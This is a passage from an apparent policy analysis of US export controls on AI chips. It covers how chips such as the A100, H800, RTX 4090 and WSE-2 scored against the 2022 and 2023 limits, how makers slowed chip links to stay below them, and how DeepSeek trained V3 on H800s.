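Nvidia has published differing figures for the H100. One edition of the data sheet (Nvidia, 2024) has rounder numbers, which give scores of 16,000 for the server-board version and 12,800 for the plug-in card, instead of 15,832 and 12,104. BIS told exporters to use the highest value a manufacturer claims, so the rounder numbers would count. The H100 is far above the 4,800 limit either way. But the two scores for the plug-in card differ by almost 6 percent, and the A100 exceeds the limit by only 4 percent, so a discrepancy of this size could determine whether a chip near the limit is controlled.

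The license requirement also applies to chips designed by Chinese companies and made abroad. Kendler mentioned "PRC chip designs" at the briefing. The leading Chinese designers relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer whose factories use American equipment, so TSMC would need a license to deliver a finished chip above both limits to China.

Biren, a start-up in Shanghai, presented the BR100 in August 2022. The company announced speeds of 2,048 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,024 trillion at 16 bits. Both speeds give a score of 16,384, slightly above the H100's.

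The transfer rate was much closer to the limit. The BR100 has eight of Biren's own BLink connections, each of which carries 64 gigabytes per second in both directions together, and a fifth-generation PCI Express connection:

8 × 64 + 128 = 640 GB/s.

Without PCI Express, the total would be 512, and the BR100 would have needed no license under 3A090. BIS never clearly explained whether exporters should add up different kinds of connections. Biren also advertised an external bandwidth of 2.3 terabytes per second, nearly four times the limit, but that figure most likely includes about 1.64 terabytes per second of traffic to the chip's main memory, which doesn't count toward the limit.

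Biren soon published a lower transfer rate that put the chip under the limit. But in October 2023, BIS added Biren and Moore Threads, another Chinese GPU designer, to the Entity List, according to *All In*, an analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group. Biren then needed a license for foreign production regardless of its chips' specifications.

### Chips that are hard to classify

AMD's MI250X has two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Together they score 6,128, but each die alone would score 3,064. The MI250X is therefore above the limit only if the package counts as one integrated circuit. That is the natural reading, but BIS had not said so explicitly. The MI210 has one die of the same type and scores 2,896. Two MI210s have the same peak speed as one MI250, and a Chinese company could buy them without a license.

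The MI250X and the MI250 are also the only chips in the table that would reach 4,800 on 64-bit arithmetic alone. AMD designed them largely for scientific simulation, and the matrix units of the MI250X run at 95.7 teraFLOPS at 64 bits, which gives a score of 6,125. The H100 scores 4,288 at 64 bits. The H100 is fastest at 8 bits, but the MI250X is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so its score drops to 3,064. A company running trained models at 8 bits would get little more speed from an MI250X than from an L40, which was not subject to the license requirement.

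Google's TPU v4 was the closest chip below the line. Its score of 4,400 is about 8 percent short of the limit if the bit length is that of the numbers it multiplies. But the chip adds the products in 32 bits, so on a strict reading of the 2022 text it would score 8,800. Its transfer rate is also uncertain. Google's engineers have described six links of 50 gigabytes per second each way, which total 600, exactly the limit, while *How To Scale Your Model* uses 45 gigabytes per second, which gives 540. Depending on which bit length and transfer rate an exporter used, the TPU v4 could reach both limits, one of them or neither. Google didn't have to settle the question for customers, because it rents out these chips through its cloud service rather than selling them.

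Huawei announced the Ascend 910 in 2019 with a speed of 256 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, for a score of 4,096. It later advertised a computer cabinet with 64 of these chips whose total speed works out to about 320 teraFLOPS per chip, which would give a score of about 5,120, above the limit. The chip fell outside 3A090 in either case because its links are less than half as fast as the entry required. This made little practical difference to Huawei, which was on the Entity List and had lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020.

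Baidu, the Chinese search company, published even less about its Kunlun 2. The chip's known speeds, 256 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 128 trillion at 16 bits, both give a score of 2,048. The reported transfer rate of about 200 gigabytes per second comes from descriptions of an eight-chip server and may not include every connection. The rate would have to be three times as high to reach the limit, and even then the chip's score would be too low for the rule to cover it.

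### Fast chips with slow links

The WSE-2 was the most powerful chip that 3A090 did not cover. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimeters across, into dozens or hundreds of chips. Cerebras, a company in California, leaves most of the wafer in one piece, as a single chip with 850,000 small cores. Each core can perform eight 16-bit operations per cycle, at about 1.1 billion cycles per second:

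850,000 × 8 × 1.1 billion ≈ 7,500 trillion operations per second.

The score is therefore about 120,000, or 25 times the limit. Cerebras has often advertised much higher speeds, but those figures apply only when the chip can skip many zeros.

The computer that Cerebras builds around the WSE-2 has twelve Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits per second, which together carry 150 gigabytes per second each way, or 300 both ways. Cerebras does not publish a separate rate for the wafer, but if the ports are a fair guide, the chip had half the transfer rate needed for 3A090 to apply. The much larger traffic among its 850,000 cores does not count because it never leaves the integrated circuit.

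The intact wafer falls below the transfer-rate limit, and cutting it up would not have made it subject to the rule either. It consists of 84 identical sections, which would be separate chips in an ordinary design. If Cerebras cut them apart and connected them with equally fast links, each would have a very high transfer rate, but its score of about 1,400 would be below the performance limit.

This gap mattered little in practice, since a Cerebras system cost millions of dollars and the company had few customers. But it weakens the argument that a chip with slow external links is unsuited to large-scale training. Smaller chips need fast links to exchange partial results, while a wafer-sized chip can do much of that exchange internally.

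Biren's BR104 is a plug-in card with one of the BR100's two dies. Its score of 8,192 is 64 percent higher than the A100's, but it has only three BLink connections, and its total transfer rate, including PCI Express, is about 320 gigabytes per second. Because of that low rate, Biren, which had announced the card before the rule, did not have to change it to stay outside 3A090.

At the other extreme are chips with fast links and almost no arithmetic. Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, which directs traffic in data-center networks, can transfer 3,200 gigabytes per second in each direction at the same time. That is more than ten times the transfer-rate threshold in 3A090, but the chip's low performance score kept it out of the entry. Few chips that do substantial arithmetic meet the transfer-rate threshold but fall below the score threshold, because designers rarely give a slow processor such expensive links.

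### Data-center chips below both limits

Chinese companies could still buy several capable data-center chips whose performance did not trigger a license requirement. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, scores 2,000, but OpenAI had used it to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The A30 is a smaller version of the A100. Two A30s together perform 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than one A100, although their links are slower.

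BIS's decision to count dense speeds lowered the scores of some of these chips. With sparsity, the A30 would score 5,280 and the L40 5,792. Both would still have fallen outside 3A090, because their transfer rates are far below 600.

The L40 has a surprisingly low score for its hardware. According to Nvidia, it uses the same AD102 chip design as the RTX 4090, with more Tensor Cores switched on (568 instead of 512), and is faster on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Yet the listed 8-bit speed is 362 teraFLOPS for the L40 and 661 for the RTX 4090, so the gaming card scores almost twice as high. Nvidia gives no reason for the difference. In August 2023, it announced the L40S, another data-center card with the AD102 design, at about 733 teraFLOPS, which gives a score of about 5,860. The L40S has no NVLink, so it too was outside the 2022 version of 3A090.

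*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* gives the most systematic classification of Nvidia's products, covering 102 of them. None of the GPUs released before 2019 was subject to the 2022 or 2025 limits. The study counts only NVLink speed as the transfer rate and excludes PCI Express. This doesn't change the result for the A100 or H100, but it would have misclassified a chip like the BR100. The study also leaves out consumer cards, where the 2022 score gave its strangest results.

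### The RTX 4090

Nvidia released the RTX 4090 on October 12, 2022, five days after BIS announced the rule. It is a graphics card for playing games on a personal computer and cost $1,599 at launch. Nvidia lists its dense speed as 330.3 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, so the score is

330.3 × 16 = 5,284.8.

This score is 10 percent above the limit and 6 percent above the A100's score. The 8-bit and 4-bit speeds give the same result. Nvidia's headline figure of 1.3 petaFLOPS (1,300 teraFLOPS) is an 8-bit speed with sparsity.

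The RTX 4090 has no NVLink, so it exchanges data with the rest of the computer over fourth-generation PCI Express, at 64 gigabytes per second. Its three DisplayPort outputs and one HDMI output add only about 18 gigabytes per second, based on the port speeds Nvidia gives for the previous generation. The card therefore needed no license for China, even though its chip was above the arithmetic limit.

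No earlier gaming card from Nvidia had come close to 4,800. The RTX 3090, from 2020, scores 2,272, and the slightly faster RTX 3090 Ti scores 2,560. Nvidia doubled the 3090 Ti's score with the RTX 4090 by raising the number of Tensor Cores from 336 to 512 and the clock speed from 1.86 to 2.52 billion cycles per second. The links between cards became slower, however, because Nvidia dropped NVLink, which can connect two RTX 3090s at about 113 gigabytes per second.

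The transfer-rate condition thus served the purpose CSIS attributed to it. Without it, BIS would have stopped sales to China of the RTX 4090, a new gaming card, nine days after its release, when the chip controls took effect. But the condition also exempted the WSE-2, a far more powerful chip.

The RTX 4090's score also exaggerates its speed for training. The card reaches 330.3 teraFLOPS only if it keeps running totals in 16 bits. Developers usually want 32-bit totals in training, because rounding errors build up when a chip adds thousands of small products. Nvidia lists the card at 165.2 teraFLOPS with 32-bit totals. The A100 still runs at its full 312 teraFLOPS in that mode, so it is almost twice as fast despite its lower score. The RTX 4090's 8-bit speed does not drop with longer totals, but few developers were training models at 8 bits in 2022.

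### Training on gaming cards

The RTX 4090 and RTX 3090 each have 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with up to 80 on an A100. The usual training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. One card can therefore train a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters this way, and fewer in practice because it must also store intermediate results.

Eight RTX 4090s have 192 gigabytes between them. That is enough for the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which needs 160, if the developers divide everything evenly among the cards. Each card then has 4 gigabytes left for intermediate results. It also has to collect the missing weights from the other cards during the forward pass, collect them again during the backward pass, and finally exchange gradients. Each of these three operations moves seven-eighths of 20 gigabytes, so every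 card receives

3 × 17.5 GB = 52.5 GB.

With so little free memory, a card might have to process 16,384 tokens in four portions of 4,096 and repeat the exchange for each one. Each portion takes 1.5 seconds of calculation at 165.2 teraFLOPS and 1.6 seconds of exchange over PCI Express. Eight A100s dividing the model the same way have enough memory to process all 16,384 tokens per chip at once.

| | Eight A100s (80 GB) | Eight RTX 4090s |
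|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 192 GB |
| Speed of each chip, 16 bits with 32-bit totals | 312 teraFLOPS | 165 teraFLOPS |
| Link speed each way | 300 GB/s | 32 GB/s |
| Time per step, no overlap | 3.3 s | 12.5 s |
| Time per step, full overlap | 3.2 s | 6.6 s |

At peak speeds, the gaming cards take two to four times as long, depending on how well developers can overlap calculation with data exchange. The real gap is probably wider because Nvidia's standard driver does not allow RTX 4090s to send data to each other directly, so the data has to pass through the server's main memory.

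However, eight RTX 4090s cost $12,800 at the launch price, roughly what a company might have paid for a single A100. A buyer who cannot get or afford A100s has good reason to choose the gaming cards for a model of this size.

The disadvantages of gaming cards grow with the size of the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 1,600 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least 67 RTX 4090s or 20 A100s. The gaming cards would need nine eight-card servers, and much of the data they exchange would have to cross the network between servers. Using more cards also takes more power and space and leads to more frequent failures. A company could train such a model this way, but it would need a compelling reason to do so.

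Gaming cards are much better suited to smaller jobs. The finished 10-billion-parameter model takes 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and fits on one card for inference. Developers can also adjust an existing model by training a small number of additional weights, which needs far less memory than training the whole model. The smaller jobs include some that BIS cared about, such as running a facial recognition system.

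Chinese buyers did use the cards for AI. Press reports from late 2023 and early 2024 described workshops in China that took RTX 4090s apart and mounted the processors on slimmer boards with different fans, so that several would fit in a server. Some sellers later offered cards with the memory doubled to 48 gigabytes, which removes much of the memory problem but does not fix the slow links between cards. The reports show that there was demand, but not that anyone in China trained a leading model on such cards.

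*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes some consumer GPUs as suitable for "some compute-intensive workloads" and as potential substitutes for data-center chips. Training an advanced model typically takes thousands of specialized chips, so a few consumer cards don't threaten the controls. A large stockpile might, and IAPS examines three scenarios in which Chinese buyers build one.

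### Chips not marketed for data centers

When the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer-rate condition in October 2023, it needed another way to separate gaming cards from accelerators. The new test was whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". If it is not, and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, 3A090 does not apply to it.

This exclusion covers many gaming cards that would otherwise have fallen under the new limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more belongs to the top tier if its density is at least 5.92. The RTX 4080 has a TPP of 3,119 and a die area of 378.6 square millimeters, for a density of 8.2, so without the exclusion it would have been in the same tier as the H100. According to the BIS rule, the exclusion is meant to keep the expanded limits from covering more and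 more non-data-center chips over time.

A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more stays in the top tier. For these cards, BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which also covers data-center chips in the second tier. To use it for China, a seller must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale and can refuse the exception. Sellers may not use it for military buyers or purposes.

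The table shows how the 2023 rule treated some of the chips from this section, and how it would have treated the same hardware if the maker had sold it for data centers.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China | Treatment if marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | license | (already is) |
| L40 | 2,896 | 4.8 | notification | (already is) |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | notification | license |
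| RTX 4080 | 3,119 | 8.2 | outside 3A090 | license |
| RTX 3090 | 2,272 | 3.6 | outside 3A090 | notification |

Sellers had been free to export the RTX 4090, but they now had to notify BIS before some exports, and BIS could reject the notification. Nvidia named the card as an affected product in October 2023 and, at the end of the year, introduced a slower version for China with a TPP just under 4,800. Sellers could still ship the original card to most of the world without a license. Among the countries to which BIS extended the chip controls in 2023, they had to notify BIS only for exports to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo.

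BIS placed chips like the RTX 4090 in an intermediate category. They are less powerful than the main data-center chips but can be used to train large AI systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". This fits the calculation above, since a buyer with enough money and patience can partly compensate for slow links and small memories. It is less clear why the RTX 4080, which has three-fifths of the RTX 4090's score and two-thirds of its memory, should need no notification. BIS seems to have accepted this to avoid reviewing ordinary consumer sales, and it asked the public for ways to draw the line more precisely.

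The distinction between data-center and consumer cards depends heavily on how the manufacturer describes its product. The L40 has twice the RTX 4090's memory, with error correction, and relies on a server's airflow for cooling. Nvidia's license for its gaming drivers also prohibits most data-center use. But both cards use the same silicon, and the Chinese workshops showed that a determined buyer can change the rest.

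A card marketed to people who train neural networks can still qualify as a non-data-center product if its maker expects them to use it in a desktop computer. Nvidia, for example, wrote that the RTX 3090 was built for "creators, data scientists, AI developers, and extreme gamers".

*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) proposes replacing this "marketing-based" distinction with limits on a chip's architecture. Designers could then build gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI, and officials could check the hardware instead of how it is marketed. But recent games use AI too. Nvidia's cards run neural networks on their Tensor Cores to sharpen images and generate extra frames, so a limit strict enough to make a card poor at training could also make it worse for games.

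BIS kept the ceiling for freely sold gaming cards at 4,800, the figure it had taken from the A100. Nvidia's next flagship gaming card, the RTX 5090 of January 2025, scores about 6,700. If gaming cards continue to improve, lower-end models will also exceed the ceiling, and more consumer sales to China will need either a notification or a slower chip.

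## Chips redesigned to stay under the transfer-rate limit

Entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it reached both limits, so a chipmaker could keep selling a product in China by staying below one of them. Nvidia, Biren and Intel all slowed their chips' data links. By the summer of 2023, Chinese companies could buy versions of the controlled chips that did arithmetic at full speed.

Slowing the H100's links to other chips, rather than its calculations, was an easy choice for Nvidia. To bring the score below 4,800, Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's 16-bit speed from 989 teraFLOPS to less than 300, making every calculation take more than three times as long. Slower links add time only when a chip has to wait for data from another.

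The choice to slow the links is less obvious for the A100, whose score is only 4 percent above the limit. Nvidia could have lowered the clock speed slightly and kept the links as they were. In the earlier example with eight chips, making the links a third slower caused a loss of between 2 and 12 percent, so slightly slower arithmetic might have been the smaller loss. But the 2022 text was too ambiguous for Nvidia to rely on such a small cut. An official who took the bit length from the A100's 32-bit running totals would have calculated a score of nearly 10,000, which a 4 percent cut would have left far above the limit. The August notice to Nvidia also covered chips roughly equivalent to the A100, and an A100 with a slightly slower clock would plainly have been one of them.

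### The A800 and H800

Nvidia confirmed the first of these chips, the A800, in November 2022. It told Reuters that production had begun in the third quarter, according to a report reprinted by The Express Tribune. If Nvidia meant the calendar quarter, it started making the A800 before BIS published the limits and must have worked from the August notice. According to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*, the Chinese server manufacturers Inspur and H3C were soon producing machines with the chip.

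The A800 has the A100's 16-bit speed of 312 teraFLOPS, but its NVLink connections carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to a product guide from the server maker Lenovo. The H800 followed in March 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the H800's NVLink speed as 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 on the H100. The paper is from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that used the server-board version of the chip. For the plug-in version, TechPowerUp reported a cut from 600 to 300 gigabytes per second.

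| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | Score | NVLink, both ways (GB/s) | Total with PCI Express (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 464 |
| H100, server-board version | 989 | 15,832 | 900 | 1,028 |
| H800, server-board version | 989 | 15,832 | 400 | 528 |

DeepSeek's measurements support the 16-bit speed listed for the H800. Zhao and colleagues report that their chips sustained 432 teraFLOPS in training, or 43.7 percent of the peak, which puts the peak at about 988 teraFLOPS.

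Each NVLink connection on these chips carries 50 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, so the 400 gigabytes per second of the A800 and H800 corresponds to eight links. The A100 has 12 and the H100 has 18. Nvidia could have stayed under the limit with ten links on the A800 (564 gigabytes per second, including PCI Express) and nine on the H800 (578). The wider margin may have been a precaution, since BIS had not explained how to calculate the rate.

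Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted rate. The chip analysts Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, were less sure. They noted that Nvidia's earlier software limits on cryptocurrency mining had proved reversible, and said the A800's limit could be too unless Nvidia had disabled the links in the hardware. They gave no example of anyone restoring the full speed.

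Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed in 64-bit calculations. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to regulatory compliance too, but 3A090 did not require it once the links were slow enough. A more likely reason is the separate rule on supercomputers, which applied to systems with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits in a limited space. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 H800s, and the same number of H100s, at 67 teraflops each, would have reached 137 petaflops.

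### Biren and Intel

Biren made a much smaller cut. The Financial Times reported in November 2022 that Biren's website now gave the BR100's transfer rate as 576 gigabytes per second instead of 640. The lower figure is what remains after removing one of the eight BLink connections:

7 × 64 + 128 = 576 GB/s.

Intel began selling a China version of its Gaudi 2 accelerator in July 2023. The ordinary Gaudi 2 has 24 Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits per second, each of which adds 25 gigabytes per second to the transfer rate, counting both directions. The China version has 21 ports, according to trade press reports. With 64 gigabytes per second for PCI Express, its total is 589 gigabytes per second, below the rule's threshold of 600. A 22nd port would have raised the total to 614.

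Biren and Intel both seem to have included PCI Express when they added up their chips' transfer rates, though BIS had not made clear whether it counted. If they had left it out, Biren would not have needed to change its chip, and Intel could have kept 23 of its 24 ports. AMD also considered versions of its MI250 and MI300 for China, according to Rhodium Group, but had not released one when BIS changed the rule.

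### What the slower links cost on paper

Slower links waste a larger share of a faster chip's time. An H800 does its share of the arithmetic in a third of the time an A800 needs, so the same wait for data takes up more of each step. The table applies the earlier example, a model with 10 billion parameters on eight chips, to all four of Nvidia's chips. As before, the chips calculate at peak speed and do not send data while they calculate.

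| Chip | Link speed each way (GB/s) | Whole step, full copies | Whole step, split layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 300 | 3.3 s | 4.2 s |
| A800 | 200 | 3.3 s | 4.7 s |
| H100 | 450 | 1.1 s | 1.7 s |
| H800 | 200 | 1.2 s | 2.5 s |

At peak speed, the H800 takes about 9 percent longer than the H100 if each chip has its own copy of the model, and 50 percent longer if the chips split every layer. At half that speed, which is more realistic, the figures fall to about 5 and 31 percent. In May 2023, Reuters reported a similar range from industry experts, who expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 percent longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks.

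However, in both columns the H800 beats the A100, the chip BIS had used to set the limits. A Chinese company that could no longer buy A100s could instead buy a chip that trained this model 1.7 to 2.8 times as fast. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, Reuters reported.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

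DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of training a leading model on these chips. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the company's own tests. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
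| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
| Final adjustment of the model's behavior | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

The main training therefore took about 54 days. DeepSeek estimated the cost of all three stages at $5.6 million, assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour. This figure excludes earlier research and test runs, as the company noted, and is not the price of the cluster.

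V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, of which the model uses eight for each token, plus one more that processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic but requires a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so a token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Without further measures, the chips would have spent about as much time on this exchange as on calculation.

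DeepSeek first decided not to split individual layers across chips during training. Zhao and colleagues explain that splitting them was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink speed. Instead, the engineers divided the model by depth into 16 stages. To fit the larger pieces into memory, they stored many intermediate results in 8 bits and recalculated others as needed.

They then designed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds text into the chain of stages from both ends at once. Each GPU usually has two portions of text to work on, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, so it can calculate with one while it exchanges data for the other. This avoids most of the waiting time, but each GPU has to hold the parameters of two stages instead of one.

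DeepSeek also adapted the model to the two kinds of connection in the cluster. Data crosses the network between servers at 50 gigabytes per second, whereas NVLink carries about 160 within a server in practice. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. A token's data crosses the network once for each of those servers, and NVLink then distributes it to the right GPUs. The chips send data to the experts in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves that part of the traffic.

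Moving data between chips also took up part of each chip. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor groups, about 15 percent, for this communication, which left the matrix units in those groups idle.

It's hard to tell how much faster V3 would have trained on H100s, because DeepSeek had no H100 cluster for comparison. Meta reported that training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model used 38 to 43 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak speed, about the same as V3's 43.7 percent on the H800. But DeepSeek did most of its multiplications at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast, so V3's training used only about 22 percent of the 8-bit peak. V3 also produces far more traffic per calculation than Llama, which has no experts.

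The speeds of the two connections indicate that the network was the bottleneck. If a token needs eight experts on four servers, and sending its data to one server takes one unit of time, the four network transfers take four units. NVLink is 3.2 times as fast, so passing the data on to eight GPUs takes at most 2.5 units. DeepSeek arranged for both to happen at the same time, so faster NVLink connections would not have shortened the exchange. BIS had not slowed the network. Each GPU's network card uses 100 of the 600 gigabytes per second that a chip could have under the rule, and DeepSeek's servers had eight such cards, as many as Nvidia's H100 servers.

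The slower NVLink therefore had little effect on the finished design's performance. But during development, DeepSeek had to rule out some ways of dividing the model, and its skilled engineers had to spend time on alternatives, which included writing low-level instructions for the chip. The company has since published its communication software, so other developers can avoid much of that work.

### Whether the limit failed

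Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2023 that the controls on AI chips were "flimsy at best". They considered the A800 and H800 as capable as the originals for practical purposes, because Nvidia had not changed the arithmetic speed or the memory bandwidth. They estimated that Chinese companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of these chips. They described a chip that Nvidia could legally have sold in China, with ten times the H100's arithmetic speed, five times its memory bandwidth and links of 500 gigabytes per second.

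They overstated their case by listing splitting layers across eight chips among the methods that a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second would not restrict. DeepSeek avoided that method in training because of the restriction. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, had called the A800 a significant downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips. His assessment was probably more accurate for developers who could not redesign their software as thoroughly as DeepSeek.

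A fixed limit on link speed might also have become a greater handicap as companies started to run very large models on tightly connected chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast a model like V3 could produce text for a user under ideal conditions. The maximum is about 67 tokens per second with GPUs connected by a 400-gigabit network, and about 1,200 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 newer GPUs that can each send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. The researchers have not tested these figures.

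Still, the limit failed to meet the goal BIS had set in 2022, which was to keep A100-level chips out of China. Chinese companies could legally buy much better chips for most of 2023. A performance loss of 5 or even 30 percent is small compared with the threefold gain in arithmetic speed from one generation to the next, and buyers could make up for it by using more chips.

A shortage of chips seems to have limited DeepSeek more than the chips' slow links did. It designed its network for up to 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000, because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints". They do not name the rules, but the US government had stopped sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

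### The end of the transfer-rate condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar conclusion about the redesigned chips. It wrote in the October 2023 rule that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had controlled a year earlier, but it did not name the chips or publish measurements. CSET, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, pointed out that BIS had now removed the parameter around which Nvidia designed its chips for China.

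The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a summary of the rule that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a criterion, so its contrary reply to a public comment seems even more likely to have been an oversight. A chip now needed a license if it scored 4,800 or more, as the A800 and H800 did. Chips that had been exempt because of their original design, not because their transfer rate was later reduced, also lost their exemption. These included Biren's BR104 and the Cerebras WSE-2. The US government put the restrictions on the most powerful chips into force on October 23, ahead of the planned date in November.

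BIS could have lowered the transfer-rate limit, for instance to 300 gigabytes per second, instead of removing it. A lower limit would have covered the A800 and H800, but Nvidia could have removed a few more links to get under it, and chips that send little data to other chips would have stayed exempt. Removing the limit closed both gaps, but BIS then had to exclude gaming cards separately.

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, told reporters that the government planned to update the rules at least once a year. Rhodium Group saw the government's willingness to revise the limits as a warning to chip designers not to spend money on another fast chip for China.

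### Performance density

Once BIS accepted that buyers could work around slow links by organizing their clusters well, it also had to consider that a company unable to buy one large chip might buy two smaller ones, each half as fast. It therefore added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by die area. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needs a license if its density is 5.92 or more.

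Nvidia's A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters, so its density is

4,992 / 826 = 6.04.

Suppose Nvidia cut the design in half and sold the halves as separate chips. Each would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, and under the 2022 rule neither would have needed a license. But each half would also have half the area:

2,496 / 413 = 6.04.

Splitting an A100 in half would not change its density, so both halves would need a license under the new rule. Thirds would also need one, with a TPP of 1,664 each, but quarters would not, because their TPP of 1,248 is below the 1,600 threshold.

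In the earlier training example, 16 chips, each half the size of an A100 and with half its links, can do the work of eight A100s in about 4 percent more time. Each processes half as much text at half the speed, so the calculation still takes 3.15 seconds, but the exchange of gradients takes 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12. A large company could still manage this, though it would need more boards, cables and switches, and each small chip would need enough memory for its copy of the model.

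Officials told reporters that the density limit would cover Nvidia's A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*. Both chips exceed that limit, but they also score above 4,800, so removing the transfer-rate condition was enough to control them. One official said the density limit was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds", in which a company combines smaller chips to achieve similar performance.

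A seller cannot get around the rule by packaging several small pieces of silicon as one product, because their scores then count together. CSET writes that this also applies to separately packaged chips on the same circuit board. It bases this reading on the export regulations' very broad definition of an integrated circuit, but the reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement that the score describes a single chip.

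If BIS had only lowered the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600, the rule would have covered older products such as Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which has a TPP of 2,000. The V100 has almost the same area as the A100, so its density is only 2.45 and it still needs no license. CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations per second into the same area and usually use less electricity for each operation.

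A company can therefore assemble a powerful cluster from chips outside the controls. About two and a half V100s match the 16-bit speed of one A100, and a company may buy any number of V100s. Such a cluster needs more chips and more power, so the density limit raises its running costs.

A designer can also lower a chip's density by increasing its area, but CSET reports two clarifications that make this harder. Memory in separate pieces of silicon and silicon made with the older, flat type of transistor do not count toward the area, so a company cannot lower the density by adding cheap parts of these kinds. Cache memory on the main piece of silicon does count.

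A half-size A100 would need an area of only 422 square millimeters, instead of 413, for its density to fall below 5.92. That would put it in the second tier, which requires a notification instead of a license. AMD's MI210, in effect half of an MI250, is in that tier. The MI250's density is 3.76, according to Rhodium Group. BIS set the density limit 2 percent below the A100's density, and less compact designs fall below it.

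The density limit is much stricter for newer chips. The H100's density is 19.45, so a slice of it with a TPP of 2,496 would have an area of only 128 square millimeters. To get below the limit of 5.92, Nvidia would have to make the slice more than three times as large and keep arithmetic units out of most of the added area. Nvidia instead designed the H20, its next data-center product for China, as a full-size chip with lower arithmetic speed.

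## Memory speed and real workloads, which the score does not measure

A chip's score is calculated as if its arithmetic units were always busy. In practice, they often wait for data, and how long they wait depends on the chip's memory, the software and the AI model. Two chips with the same score can therefore run the same AI model at very different speeds. Nvidia's H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's score, but a language model can generate an answer for a single user faster on the H20.

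### Peak speed and achieved speed

Nvidia's A100 scores 2.5 times as high as its predecessor, the V100. *Defying Moore*, a *Communications of the ACM* article on specialized AI chips, compares how fast the two run programs from MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks.

| Program | Measured speed of the A100 relative to the V100 |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition (RNN-T) | 2.2 |
| Language processing (BERT) | 2.1 |
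| Medical image analysis (UNET) | 2.1 |
| Object detection (SSD-ResNet34) | 1.8 |
| Image classification (ResNet-50) | 1.7 |
| Recommendations (DLRM) | 1.2 |

None of the programs ran 2.5 times as fast. An A100 training ResNet-50 spends only 31 percent of its time on convolutions, the model's main form of matrix multiplication, and about half on batch normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers. Batch normalization involves little arithmetic, but the chip has to read and write every number, so faster Tensor Cores hardly speed it up.

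The A100's gain over the V100 also varies between matrix multiplications. The A100 was 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast on large ones, 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast on ones that need a lot of data for each calculation, and 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast on small ones, where fixed delays take up most of the time.

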